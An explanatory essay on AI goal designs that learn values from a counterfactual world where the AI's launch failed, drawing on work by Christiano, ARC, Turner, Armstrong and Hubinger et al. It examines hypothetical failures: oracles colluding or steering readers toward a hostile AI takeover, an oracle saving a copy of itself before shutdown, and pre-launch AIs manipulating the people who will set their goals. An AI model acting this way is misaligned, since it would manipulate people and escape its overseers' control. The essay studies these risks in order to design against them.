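Designers who accept a 1% failure rate could drop the gas and use the relay's fault as E, if that fault is random. If the relay's faults have causes such as poor maintenance, keeping the gas makes sense, because without it those causes would help select the worlds that the AI learns from. Real machines often fail to start for ordinary reasons, so designers might not need to add a relay. Making E look like one of the usual faults could be enough.

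A rare event can also become routine if it has many chances to happen. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes machines that need human feedback but consult a person only at random, with a probability of 0.001%. Otherwise, they predict what that person would have said and act on the prediction. If a group of machines makes 500,000 decisions a day, people will answer about five questions a day, and nobody will find it odd to be asked. Christiano gives this as a reason to keep the probability above zero, since someone consulted once a century may have forgotten what the job was. People would get no such practice if an AI were launched only once.

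### After the branching time

Even if everyone reacts sensibly, the two worlds become increasingly different. A failed launch changes who works late, who catches which train and what is on the news. Small changes like these affect when people conceive children, and a child conceived at a different moment is usually a different child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* makes this point about climate policy. A large programme to protect future people would change the timing of conceptions so widely, and for so long, that different people would exist, and probably no particular future person would be better off because of it.

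Turning on a powerful AI would change daily life at least as much as a climate programme would. Fifty years after the branching time, most people in each world would have been born after it, and hardly any of them would exist in the other world.

Different people would not necessarily have different values. If every baby born in France next year were replaced by a brother or sister, people there would still speak French, and the country's politics in 2050 would probably be much the same as without the replacement, because children in both worlds would learn from parents and teachers who grew up before the worlds diverged. Politics is less stable than language, though, and a close election or the death of a leader could make the two worlds develop differently.

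People in the switched-off world also lack any information the AI could have given them. Suppose they vote to ban a drug because they believe it causes heart attacks. In the actual world, the AI discovers within a week that it doesn't. If the AI's goal is whatever people would have written, and they would have written "ban the drug", the AI will work for a ban that it knows is a mistake. A helper makes the same error by handing Fred box A when the diamond is in box B. Designers can reduce the problem by asking people what they want to achieve and leaving the methods to the AI, so that people write "fewer heart attacks" instead. But people's aims also depend on what they believe, and it isn't always clear whether something is an aim or a method.

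The AI also does not protect the people whose decisions it follows. A war or an epidemic could frighten them into very different views, or kill them before they have written anything. If there is a 5% chance that nobody will be left to write on the sheet, designers have to specify what the AI should do about that 5%. The simplest rule is to ignore those worlds, but this gives more weight to societies that are good at surviving, and people might not think those societies have the best values.

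### Consulting people whom the AI protects

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that Christiano founded, took a different approach in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). ARC was mainly trying to get AI systems to answer questions honestly from what they know. An appendix uses such answers to define a utility function:

1. A woman considers the people she could become by tomorrow under the AI's various plans. In one plan the AI locks the door tonight, and in another it doesn't. She asks the AI what happens to her in each, and might reject a plan in which she misses a meal.
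2. Her favourite among those possible people takes over and makes the same kind of choice about the day after, with the AI predicting what that person would say. This continues for a very long time, and anyone in the chain may hand over to someone else whom they trust more.
3. The AI judges its possible actions today by how much the last person in the chain would like them.

Under ARC's definition, each person judges only the next short step, so nobody has to judge the distant future with today's knowledge. As in the switched-off world, the people who evaluate a world don't have to live in it, so the AI can't raise a world's score by making its inhabitants easy to please. Unlike people in the switched-off world, ARC's people live with an AI that keeps them fed and safe while they think.

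Wei Dai asked Christiano what advantage this definition had over his 2012 one, which used a simulated deliberator. Christiano had never considered the earlier version an adequate solution to controlling AI, only the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously end in disaster. His main worry, which Wei Dai had raised years before, was that an AI might become able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. A smaller worry was that the earlier definition depended on hypothetical people very unlike real ones, who might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

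In the new version, Christiano wanted the people consulted to be impossible to tell apart from real ones. No one should be able to notice that their world isn't one an AI would really bring about and conclude that their job is to work out the utility function.

Wei Dai objected that a long chain of choices could lead to a person in a world the AI considers very improbable. To gain power, an AI only has to predict likely futures, so it might never become good at predicting people in unlikely ones, especially if those worlds had unfamiliar features. Wei Dai also asked how anyone would get advice about today's decisions from a person absorbed in a life far in the future. One could copy that person into a virtual environment and explain the situation, but then the copy would know it wasn't in the real world.

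Christiano answered that he had in mind people very similar to those who would actually exist. They would say only what they wanted for their own future, much as if they were instructing their AI. But he doubted that the strongest form of the idea could work. People might grow wiser and realise that something in their past had been a mistake. If they said so, the AI would choose a different future and they would never exist, so they might keep quiet.

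The switched-off world avoids this last problem, because chance decides whether it exists and nothing its inhabitants write can change that. However, they are more likely to guess their role. Anyone who knows how the AI was designed and sees the launch fail can work out that an AI in another world may take its goal from them. They might then write what they think would be good for strangers, or use the sheet to make a political point. The relay also helps here, because it almost certainly caused the failure, so people have little reason to think about another world when they write.

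### Predicting a world that doesn't happen

An improbable world isn't necessarily a strange one, so Wei Dai's doubt isn't necessarily more serious for the switched-off world, even though that world has probability ε. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is also very improbable, but this doesn't make card players hard to predict. At the branching time, the switched-off world differs from the actual one only by a burst of noise in a wire.

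Lack of evidence is a bigger obstacle. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, real consultations supply examples for the machines to learn from. Christiano thinks a sophisticated AI could manage with very few. Someone who has heard "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping the boxes, without having seen it happen. A weaker system might have to consult people regularly, and after a single launch it would have no examples from the switched-off world.

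Christiano also suggests a test in which designers record the circumstances of a decision, ask people to deliberate about it at length, and see whether an AI or a person better predicts the result. For the switched-off world, they could run this test with panels that work for a week, or even a year, without help from AI. A good result would be evidence that the AI can predict what a panel would write. It would be much weaker evidence that the AI can predict a whole society over fifty years, because designers can't run that experiment before the launch.

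The AI that ARC describes in the appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* needs less foresight, because ARC doesn't expect it to predict the views of people in the distant future in any detail. It only has to keep people safe, build up resources and influence on their behalf, and wait until they have worked out what they want and can tell it.

People in the switched-off world never tell the AI anything, so it has to predict what they would have said, however long it waits. Waiting can still help, because the AI may get better at reasoning and learn more about the history the two worlds share.

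ARC didn't think its own version was secure either. Its method requires the AI to say how people would answer if it, or some rival, had acted differently. ARC thought that getting honest answers to such counterfactual questions might well remain an open problem even after someone built an AI that answers ordinary questions honestly. Its main reason for hope was that any AI that plans far ahead must already do some reasoning of this kind.

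### Whose values are these?

Even if the prediction were perfect, people in the actual world would still need a reason to accept it. The best argument is that the people who start deliberating in the switched-off world are us, with our memories, laws and disagreements, so they reach the conclusions we would have reached if the launch had failed. Few people would call the views of an ordinary future society illegitimate just because its members aren't born yet.

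ARC defends its chain of delegates in a similar way. Small errors could add up along the chain, with terrible results, but ARC argues that people already run this risk whenever they make choices that affect what kind of person they will be tomorrow, and that they have no other way to grow wiser.

After fifty years with a powerful AI in their schools, offices and friendships, people in the actual world might resemble us less than people in the switched-off world do. An example in ARC's appendix supports this. Suppose that breathing slightly different air does people no obvious harm but slowly ruins their judgement. If an AI imagined people in many different atmospheres and took the most common conclusion, it would mostly be relying on people whose judgement was ruined. ARC would therefore give special weight to the conditions for which people are adapted, and a world without a powerful AI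 is closer to those conditions. But ARC warns against trusting a situation merely because it would have arisen by default, since someone else may be manipulating people there.

The best argument on the other side is that people in the actual world have to live with the results. A woman may know that she would have become religious if she had married someone else, but that gives her no reason to go to church. Similarly, the fact that we would have chosen something doesn't by itself give us a reason to want it. After fifty years, the switched-off society would be rather like a neighbouring country that was once part of ours. We might learn from its laws, but we wouldn't expect to have to obey them.

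The same objection applies to keeping the AI out of people's deliberations. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a defender of ARC's approach argues that people, not competitive pressure, should determine when and how AI takes part in working out their values. The switched-off world removes the pressure from this particular AI, but people still don't make that choice, because a burst of noise determines whether the AI takes part.

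The strength of these objections depends on how much luck shaped the answer. ARC imagines someone who sees a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer, and five years later devotes his life to making paperclips. Had he seen a different advertisement, he would almost certainly have thought this a bad idea. ARC would discount his enthusiasm for that reason, without needing to understand how the advertisement worked.

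An AI could compare switched-off histories in the same way. If people write v in 95% of them, regardless of who is born or who wins elections, then v probably reflects something that people already cared about before the branching time. People in the actual world would have good reason to accept v, unless they have since learned something that people in the switched-off histories didn't know. If people write u in half the histories and v in the other half, the answer depends mostly on accidents that never happened in the actual world, and people there have little reason to let it overrule their own judgement.

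## Other AI systems in the switched-off world

The event E stops one AI at one moment. The people who built it can build another, rival developers keep building theirs, and every AI already in use keeps running. Any of these systems could influence what people write on the sheet.

The goal would still be uninfluenceable, because the AI in the actual world can't affect the switched-off world, even if other AIs are active there. But if another AI had talked people in that world into an answer, the AI in the actual world would pursue it as faithfully as one they had chosen themselves.

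### Trying again

The team whose launch has just failed is an obvious source of another AI. The two-stage switch gives them a reason to agree on a waiting period in advance, but somebody has to enforce it for as long as people deliberate.

Alex Turner met the same problem in a proposal he calls non-obstruction, which uses a switched-off world as a standard of comparison. Take a wide range of goals that people might have. An AI is non-obstructive if people can do at least as well at each of them with the AI on as with it off:

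V(goal | AI on) ≥ V(goal | AI off), for every goal in the range

where V is how well people can expect to do if they pursue that goal.

A commenter pointed out that the "AI off" world may still contain an AI, because people might respond to a failed launch by starting a second, very similar one. The second AI's own baseline is a world in which it also failed and people started a third, and so on. The two sides of the comparison then come out almost equal whatever the first AI does. For example, if the first AI would take control of the economy, its replacement would too, so the first AI would pass the test.

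The regress ends when people give up, and the commenter worried about who would still be trying by then. Suppose 99% of possible societies try again with probability 0.5 after each failure, while 1% are stubborn and try again with probability 0.99. After ten failures, about one in a thousand of the ordinary societies is still trying, compared with nine in ten of the stubborn ones. Stubborn societies then make up about 90% of those still trying.

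If a goal-reading AI followed this chain of worlds to its end, the stubborn societies would still have only 1% of the total weight, because repeated failures sort the existing worlds and don't add new ones. But the commenter suspected that an AI might find it very easy to give people in those societies what they want, and a goal that is easy to satisfy can count for far more than its probability would suggest.

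Turner replied that he meant the switched-off case to be read with some common sense, as what the designers would reasonably do with their own powers. He suggested limiting it to about a month, during which he wouldn't be much tempted to start a similar AI. That limit works for his purpose of comparing how much people can do with and without the AI. It is more of a problem for a design that reads its goal from the switched-off world, because people would have to settle what they want within the month.

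*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the same regress for an oracle that predicts what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist. When people ask it an important question, it learns that they badly want an oracle's answer. So it predicts that without it they would build another oracle and ask that one, which would reason the same way.

Asking again isn't always harmful. *What is the risk of asking a counterfactual oracle* considers someone who will succeed at a task unless an oracle predicts failure. If E erases the first oracle's answer, he asks a second oracle, which is scored only if its answer is also erased. In that case he sees no prediction and succeeds, so the second oracle's best answer is "success". He also succeeds if he reads that answer, because the second oracle was predicting a world in which he sees no oracle's answer. If he would go on to ask a third oracle, the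 second would have to account for that oracle's answer too.

### Rivals who carry on

Rival developers have not promised to wait. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier in late November 2026 as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Several other American companies build their own models, and dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive ones. New competitors can emerge quickly. The Chinese food-delivery company Meituan entered the field in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, that month.

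AI developers are months apart in capability. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Epoch AI measures the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2.

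Other estimates are larger. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. It also found the gap had been growing since January 2025. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese developers might fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

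Even the largest of these gaps is less than a year. If E stopped the world's most capable AI, a comparable one would probably exist before a panel with a year to deliberate had finished. Although the gap could widen if the leading AI was about to speed up its developers' research, and none of these benchmarks measures persuasion, a less capable AI could still change people's minds.

### Systems already in use

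AI systems released before the branching time keep running in both worlds. People in the switched-off world may ask a chatbot what to write on the sheet, or let it draft the reasons. Some of these systems may be earlier versions of the AI that E stopped, with much the same aims. Recalling these systems would be difficult, because nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

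One could fairly argue that other AI systems in the switched-off world don't matter if they only nudge opinion a little, since people in the actual world use the same chatbots and the AI is only supposed to remove its own influence. The argument is much weaker if an existing system is capable enough to decide the answer.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) studied a closely related problem in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They want to use a language model to predict what people would write in a hypothetical situation, and their main worry is that it will instead predict what an AI would write. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 continued an article about the future of AI and ended it with the statement that "an AI writer" had written it.

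They expect the problem to get worse as AI improves. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human masters, while by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. The same could happen with the statement of human values on the sheet of paper. The wiser and more thorough a statement the designers ask for, the more likely it is that an AI in the switched-off world wrote it.

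### How long people stay free of other AIs

Suppose that people start out free of any AI able to shape their opinions, and that such an AI then appears at a constant rate of 2% a month. The probability that none has appeared after t months is

P(none by month t) = e^(−0.02t)

| Time allowed for deliberation | Probability that people are still free of such an AI |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.98 |
| One year | 0.79 |
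| Five years | 0.30 |
| Ten years | 0.09 |
| Fifty years | 0.000006 |

The 2% is only an illustration, and the spread of capable developers suggests that the true rate could be much higher. Removing one developer would also help little. If ten developers each contribute 0.2% a month, permanently stopping one lowers the total to 1.8% and raises the ten-year figure from 0.09 to about 0.12.

No investigation in the actual world can establish whether a rival AI would have succeeded, because that depends partly on chance events after the branching time. A goal-reading AI therefore has to give some weight to worlds where a rival succeeded.

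A small weight can still decide what the AI does. Suppose the designers allow one month, so that 2% of switched-off worlds contain such an AI. In the other 98%, people write v, and the AI in the actual world can produce 4 units of v. In the 2%, another AI persuades people to write a third utility function, z, which assigns large numbers to things that are easy to make, so that the AI in the actual world can produce 1,000 units of z. If it can work for only one of them, the scores are

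- working for v: 0.98 × 4 = 3.92
- working for z: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

The AI works for z, although there is a 98% chance that people would have written v. It would do the same if z were worth anything above 196 units. If the share of such worlds were one in a million instead, z would have to be worth about 4 million units, but whoever writes the function can easily assign it a value that high.

The designers can prevent this by putting the functions on a common scale before the AI compares them. If they divide each function by the most the AI could achieve on it, v scores 0.98 and z scores 0.02, and the AI works for v. But if the actual world would reach 99% of the best possible result for v without the AI's help, working for v adds only 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, and the AI works for z again. Dividing each function by the difference the AI could make, instead of the most it could achieve, solves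 that case.

A common scale limits the influence of other AIs to their share of the probability. This limit is low enough for a one-month window, but after ten years their share is 91%.

### Why another AI would try to shape the answer

Another AI might influence the answer for ordinary reasons. A company's AI that promotes u because the company sells u will change what people write on the sheet, even if it has no information about the design. This probably requires fewer assumptions than any other way the answer could go wrong.

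An AI that does know about the design has a further reason to change what people write, because doing so could give it influence in the actual world, where it doesn't exist. It can't send anything there, but the AI in the actual world tries to predict what people would have written, and a good prediction will include the other AI's interference.

Whether it would make the effort depends on how it treats worlds other than its own. Wei Dai connected this with counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in decision theory. A stranger who predicts people reliably tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $100 after tails. The coin lands tails and he asks for the $100. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss, someone willing to pay can expect 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with nothing for someone who isn't.

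An AI in the switched-off world is in the position of the person who sees tails. Suppose it can give up c units of what it values there to gain g units in the actual world. Judged from before the branching time, this is worthwhile if

(1 − ε) × g > ε × c

If ε is one in a billion, a gain of 1 unit in the actual world justifies giving up almost a billion units in the switched-off world. An AI reasoning this way would spend nearly all its resources on the sheet of paper. Making E rarer does no harm in most other respects, but it strengthens this AI's motive. An AI that cares only about the world it finds itself in would spend nothing on the paper. The argument is purely theoretical, and it is unclear which kind developers are more likely to build.

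### A hostile AI and an oracle's marks

The forum user cousin_it raised this danger for counterfactual oracles, which are scored only when E erases their answers. Suppose people ask an oracle about something two days ahead, E erases the answer, and a hostile AI takes power a day later. The AI now controls the outcome, so it can make the erased answer come true and give the oracle full marks. It would do this only for an oracle whose answer, in the worlds where people read it, helps a hostile AI take power sooner. An oracle that expects this has a reason to give such an answer.

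Armstrong worked out what has to be true for the danger to arise:

- A hostile AI would take power before the oracle's prediction falls due, even if every oracle answered honestly.
- It could control the predicted quantity or the marking system by then.
- It is willing to give something up in its own world for the sake of worlds in which people read the answer.
- The answer can carry enough information to change what its readers do, and it takes effect before the prediction falls due.

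Only the hostile AI needs the unusual attitude to other worlds. The oracle can reason about ordinary causes and effects because its marks actually depend on what the hostile AI does after an erasure.

With several oracles, the effect can spread backwards in time. If one oracle's answer makes the hostile AI arrive a day sooner, the AI may be in time to reward an earlier oracle. This can repeat for as long as the prediction periods overlap. Armstrong noted that such a chain can hasten a hostile AI's arrival but can't produce one if none would ever have appeared.

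cousin_it also pointed out that the danger grows if people rely on oracles to build a safe AI. When E silences the oracles, the safe project slows down and a hostile AI becomes more likely, and those are the worlds the oracles predict. A goal-reading design has the same weakness. If its AI would have held dangerous rivals in check, then the switched-off world is where those rivals do best.

cousin_it concluded that people shouldn't use oracles that give long answers. Wei Dai thought this too categorical, because such an oracle might still be the best option available, depending on the probabilities. The goal-reading case needs fewer conditions than the oracle case, since the hostile AI doesn't have to control a marking system. It only has to get something written on a sheet of paper.

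### Two oracles with separate erasures

Suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle, A and B, and independent random events erase each oracle's answer with a probability of one in a thousand. Out of a million questions put to both, about 1,000 of A's answers are erased, and people still read B's answer to about 999 of those questions. So each oracle learns almost entirely from worlds that the other has influenced.

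*Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of OpenAI and DeepMind both asking about the price of semiconductors. Each company's oracle ignores the effect of its own prediction but has to allow for the effect of the other's. In the earlier experiment with invented companies, one company makes 7.8 when the public reads a prediction of 6. If oracle B predicts 6 for that company, oracle A should predict 7.8. B should then predict 8.88, A should predict about 9.5, and their predictions converge on 10.5. This is the self-confirming prediction that the erasures were meant to avoid, and the oracles approach it without intending to manipulate anyone.

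The oracles could also deliberately help each other. Neither oracle's score depends on what happens when people read its own answer, so each can give an answer that leads its readers to raise the other's score. Each would gain in 999 out of every 1,000 cases that count towards its score, and lose only in the one where both answers are erased. They needn't communicate if each expects the other to reason as it does. An oracle that merely suspects there are others might behave the same way, even if there are none.

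In this case, the oracles' answers could lead people to build a hostile AI, so there doesn't have to be one in the future to begin with. Armstrong also showed that it isn't enough to make A consider only the causal effects of its answer. If B has already committed to the exchange and A knows this, A's best response is to go along with it.

He proposed a rule that would stop A from taking part:

1. A supposes that it will give some fixed default answer, and that any copy of its reasoning elsewhere will do the same.
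2. It works out how B would respond to that.
3. It gives the best answer to B's response, treating that response as settled.

B then gains nothing by offering A a favour, because A has already assumed that it won't return the favour. But A must know which oracle it is, and it must recognise when B is only pretending to be committed. Armstrong added that an agent with this rule would want to build a successor without the rule, so designers would have to prevent A from replacing itself.

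### Erasing everything at once

Armstrong's simplest remedy is to score A only when chance has erased both its own answer and those of all the other oracles that publish before its prediction falls due. No oracle's answer then affects the worlds in which A is scored.

The erasures would need a common cause. If ten oracles each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of erasure, the chance that all ten lose their answers is one in 10³⁰, and no one would ever see an example. If a single random number generator controls all ten erasures, the chance stays at one in a thousand. Competing companies, in countries that don't trust each other, would then have to connect their systems to the same device and not tamper with it.

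For a goal-reading design, the equivalent is an event that stops every powerful AI from running. Such an event is much harder to define than noise in one wire, because it would have to cover unannounced projects, models on private computers, and systems built after the branching time. It would also create an emergency for the people writing on the sheet. If every advanced AI stopped on the same morning, people would suspect an attack, and firms and hospitals that depended on the systems would be in trouble.

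*Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggests instead that people in the hypothetical world would have a very simple oracle that gives a fixed set of probabilities. They would have less reason to build another, and the world would look more like ours. But somebody would have to choose those probabilities, and people's decisions would depend on that choice.

### Shorter windows and fewer samples

Designers could also give other AIs less time to appear. Turner's month would do this. Armstrong considered oracles that predict only a few minutes ahead, since a hostile AI would then have to take over almost instantly. He also thought it would be enough if no oracle covered a certain date, because a chain of influence can't cross that gap. After an erasure, people could stop using oracles and live on insurance until the prediction falls due.

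This suits predictions of share prices better than questions about values. At a rate of 2% a month, a one-month window has a 98% chance of being free of other AIs, but people can't think very far in a month. Asking for more than people could plausibly do in that time makes the problem worse because, as Hubinger and colleagues explain, when a predictor has to assume that a very hard problem was solved within weeks, the most likely explanation is that an AI solved it.

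One idea is to divide a long task into many short ones that run in parallel. The results can't simply feed into one another, because people who saw a year's worth of research appear overnight would again have reason to infer that AI was involved. QACI, which chains hypothetical days together, avoids this inference by inserting each day's text directly. But the people in the chain still have an advanced document of unknown origin.

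The risk also adds up across parallel runs. If each sampled world has an independent probability p of containing a hostile AI, designers can expect to meet one after about 1/p samples. At 2% a month, that is about 50 samples of one month or 5 samples of one year. This limit disappears if the worlds all have the same outcome. If the predictor can already determine whether such AIs are likely, and only the designers are unsure, the first sample carries nearly all the risk.

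A goal-reading AI weighs all the worlds at once instead of reading a few. Its designers could have it follow the most common answer, so that a minority of worlds with other AIs couldn't change the result. At 2% a month, such worlds become the majority after just under three years. They could decide the result sooner if people in the remaining worlds disagreed.

An entrant in Armstrong's contest for oracle questions proposed a refinement of this idea, borrowed from the methods that protect individual patients in medical databases. The oracle predicts a hundred possible messages from people after an erasure, and the designers read only a summary with random noise added. They choose the noise so that changing any one message can change the probability of any summary by at most a factor of 1.01. If hostile AIs wrote ten of the hundred messages, they could change that probability by at most a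 factor of 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.1. The method works for a count of how many people wrote u, but the noise would completely scramble a treatise on ethics. A critic objected that the method ruled out most of the questions worth asking.

### Choosing worlds without powerful AI

The most direct remedy is to ignore every switched-off world in which another powerful AI appears. This brings back the problem with the saboteurs, because in worlds without AI, something often prevented it.

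Suppose that in 5% of possible histories, a war, a collapse or a strict worldwide ban stops AI development soon after the branching time. In the other 95%, a powerful AI appears at the usual rate of 2% a month. After ten years, the histories that are still free of AI are all of the 5%, plus 0.95 × 0.09, or about 8.6%. So the share with a war, collapse or ban has risen from 5% to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.086) ≈ 0.37

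Over fifty years, it rises to 99.99%. The AI would then take its goal almost entirely from people who had lived through a catastrophe or under a ban, although neither was likely at the branching time.

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately accept this drawback. They suggest asking a predictor to assume a disaster at the factories that make computer chips, a severe solar flare, or even a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. That may be reasonable for getting those researchers' technical results, but it is a poor way to find out what people like us want.

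They also found that making such assumptions stranger excludes more future AIs but makes it more likely that a powerful AI already exists in secret. A language model can take only observations as given, such as news reports of a war, and a hidden AI might be able to fake them. Suppose the model gives a 0.1% probability that such an AI exists. If the designers ask it to assume reports that would otherwise have a probability of 1%, the probability that a hidden AI is behind them rises to about 9%. If the reports would otherwise have a probability of 0.01%, it rises to about 91%.

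The same reasoning applies to random erasure, which Hubinger and colleagues considered. In their version, people commit to ignoring the predictor's output whenever a random number generator produces a certain result. But the predictor might assign some probability to a hidden AI having tampered with the generator, and other predictors would still be operating. They concluded that it is probably necessary to assume a world with no powerful AI at all. A goal-reading AI can avoid part of this difficulty because its designers define E as the noise itself rather than a report of it, but the other systems remain a problem.

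Another option is to predict a period before powerful AI existed, when a hidden powerful AI is much less likely. A goal-reading design would then need an earlier branching time, so people in the switched-off world would lack everything we have learned since, and the AI would have more unobserved history to predict. A predictor that has information about the later period might also treat a different past as fiction, or treat any past as one that must lead to its own creation.

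Designers who want a world without AI must also define what they are excluding. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that many ordinary programs make predictions that affect what they predict, and that people can create a self-fulfilling prophecy without any machine, as in a stock-market bubble. A broad definition would remove much of the modern economy, while a narrow one would leave some influential systems running. People who have never had advanced AI may also be the wrong ones to ask about it, because although they could still do useful research on AI safety, they would have no experience of deciding whether to delay a powerful AI, or of living with one.

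## Influence through the history the two worlds share

Even if no rival AI ever appears in the switched-off world, the AI that E stopped may already have affected the people there. E removes the AI only from the branching time onwards, so it leaves in place anything the AI did earlier and anything people did because they expected the AI to behave in a certain way.

### What must not depend on the AI's policy

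A policy is a complete rule for what an AI does in every situation it might meet. For a goal-reading design to be safe from manipulation, nothing that fixes the goal in the switched-off world may depend on the AI's policy. In the sheet-of-paper example, this means that for any two policies π and π′,

P(people write u | E, π) = P(people write u | E, π′)

To see what could break this equation, let h be a complete shared history. The left-hand side is then

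Σ P(h | E, π) × P(u | h, E, π), summed over all shared histories h

and by Bayes' rule

P(h | E, π) = P(h | π) × P(E | h, π) / P(E | π)

So the condition holds if the policy makes no difference to any of these:

- P(h | π), the probability of each history up to the branching time
- P(E | h, π), the probability of the event after a given history
- P(u | h, E, π), the probability that people write u after that history and the event

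Keeping the AI off takes care of the last item. The other two need safeguards of their own.

Armstrong and colleagues' definition of an uninfluenceable learning process similarly requires that the reward function not be a "causal descendant" of the policy, meaning that no path of arrows leads from the policy to the reward function. In their causal graph, the policy and the environment are separate starting points, and the policy affects the world only through the agent's actions. Their counterfactual method meets the condition in any world that fits this graph. But the graph leaves out anyone who works out the agent's policy and acts on that knowledge before the agent has done anything.

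*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains what such a graph leaves out by comparing two people. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, and he doesn't have to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy is part of the world she tries to change, and that world may contain copies of her or reliable predictions of her actions. An AI whose designers studied it for years before launch is in Emmy's position.

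### An AI that runs before the event

The AI has already started work by the time E erases its answer. A commenter on *Problems with counterfactual oracles* pointed out that designers have to give an oracle at least a little time to think and train before they shut it down. A clever enough oracle might use that time to save a copy of itself elsewhere. If it did so before E could happen, the copy would be at large in both worlds.

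Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes an AI meant to pursue one utility function if people press a button and another if they don't. Very rarely, a hidden mechanism jams the button, and equally rarely it presses the button. The AI's utility depends only on what happens in those rare worlds, where pushing the button makes no difference, so the AI has no reason to push it or to guard it.

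In some of the worlds that count, however, people press the jammed button, see that nothing happens and try to stop the AI with bombs. The AI can prevent the attack by manipulating people beforehand. Since it can't tell whether the button will jam, it has to manipulate them in every world. Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs, but thought this solution brittle and unrealistic.

A goal-reading AI has the same opportunity if it runs before the branching time, and most systems run many times before their official launch. Suppose a version in testing talks to the staff who would write on the sheet after a failed launch, and raises the probability that they write u from 0.2 to 0.3. With the usual payoffs of 10 units of u or 4 of v, this raises the finished AI's expected payoff by 0.6 units. The staff changed their minds before the two worlds separated, so the change is in both. The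 goal formula doesn't correct for it, because it removes only the effects of what the AI does after the branching time.

This influence can be unintentional. Staff who have worked with a test version for a year may think differently about what an AI should do, whatever the test version was trying to achieve.

Earlier answers can have the same effect. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that people who lose an answer will probably rephrase the question and ask again. If they read the oracle's answer on Monday and E erases the oracle's answer to a rephrased question on Tuesday, Tuesday's switched-off world still contains Monday's answer. The oracle then learns from a world it has influenced, even though the erasure worked.

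Designers can handle all these cases by having E stop the first training run from starting. They also have to define E to cover every earlier version of the system, because any version that E leaves running is just another AI in the switched-off world.

### Newcomb's problem

An AI that has never run can still affect people who predict what it will do. Whether it has a reason to exploit this depends on how it reasons about its own choices. Philosophers have argued about the right way to do that since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969.

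In Newcomb's problem, as *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes it, a woman stands in front of a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the woman would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The predictor has gone, and nothing can change the contents.

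Under evidential decision theory, the woman should choose the action that would be the best news. She can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 if she takes only the opaque box and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 if she takes both, so she should take only the opaque box.

Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. If the probability that the opaque box is full is p, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So she should take both, although people who reason like this usually leave with $1,000.

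Under policy-based decision theory, she should choose the policy that is best to have, counting the effects of other people having predicted it. If her policy is to take one box, she will almost certainly find the million in it, so she should take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048.

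An evidential reasoner conditions on her action, a causal reasoner intervenes on it, and a policy-based reasoner intervenes on the rule that produces it. Intervening on the rule also changes any accurate model of the rule that someone else has.

Evidential and policy-based reasoners agree about Newcomb's problem but not about two other cases. In the first, an imaginary lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential reasoner refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, but a policy-based reasoner smokes because the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of anyone's behaviour.

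In the second case, both boxes are transparent, and the woman can see the million. An evidential reasoner now takes both boxes, because she already knows what they contain. A policy-based reasoner still leaves the $1,000, because people with a policy of taking it hardly ever see a full box.

### Predicting the AI before a launch

The designers of a goal-reading AI can be in the predictor's position. Suppose that before the launch they predict whether the AI will follow policy a and begin its work in hospitals, or follow policy b and begin in factories. Their predictions are right 90% of the time. They also choose who will write on the sheet if the launch fails, and they pick people from the sector they expect to lose the AI's help. Hospital staff would write u with probability 0.8, and factory staff with probability 0.2.

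The designers make the prediction and choose the writers before the branching time, so both are part of the shared history. An AI that counts the correlation between its policy and their prediction calculates

- under policy a: P(u) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
- under policy b: P(u) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

Suppose that wherever the AI starts, it can later produce 10 units of u or 4 of v, depending on what it concludes people would have written. Policy a is then worth 0.74 × 10 + 0.26 × 4 = 8.44, and policy b is worth 0.26 × 10 + 0.74 × 4 = 5.56. So the AI starts in the hospitals to make it more likely that people in another world wrote u.

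A causal reasoner treats the prediction as settled. If it assigns probability q to the designers having predicted a, then P(u) is 0.2 + 0.6q under either policy. Both policies have the same value, so it has no reason to prefer the hospitals.

The difference matters more when policy a does harm. Suppose that starting in the hospitals wastes 2 units.

| How the AI reasons | Value of policy a, after losing 2 units | Value of policy b | Choice |
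|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the correlation | 6.44 | 5.56 | a |
| Causal, with q = 0.5 | 5 | 7 | b |

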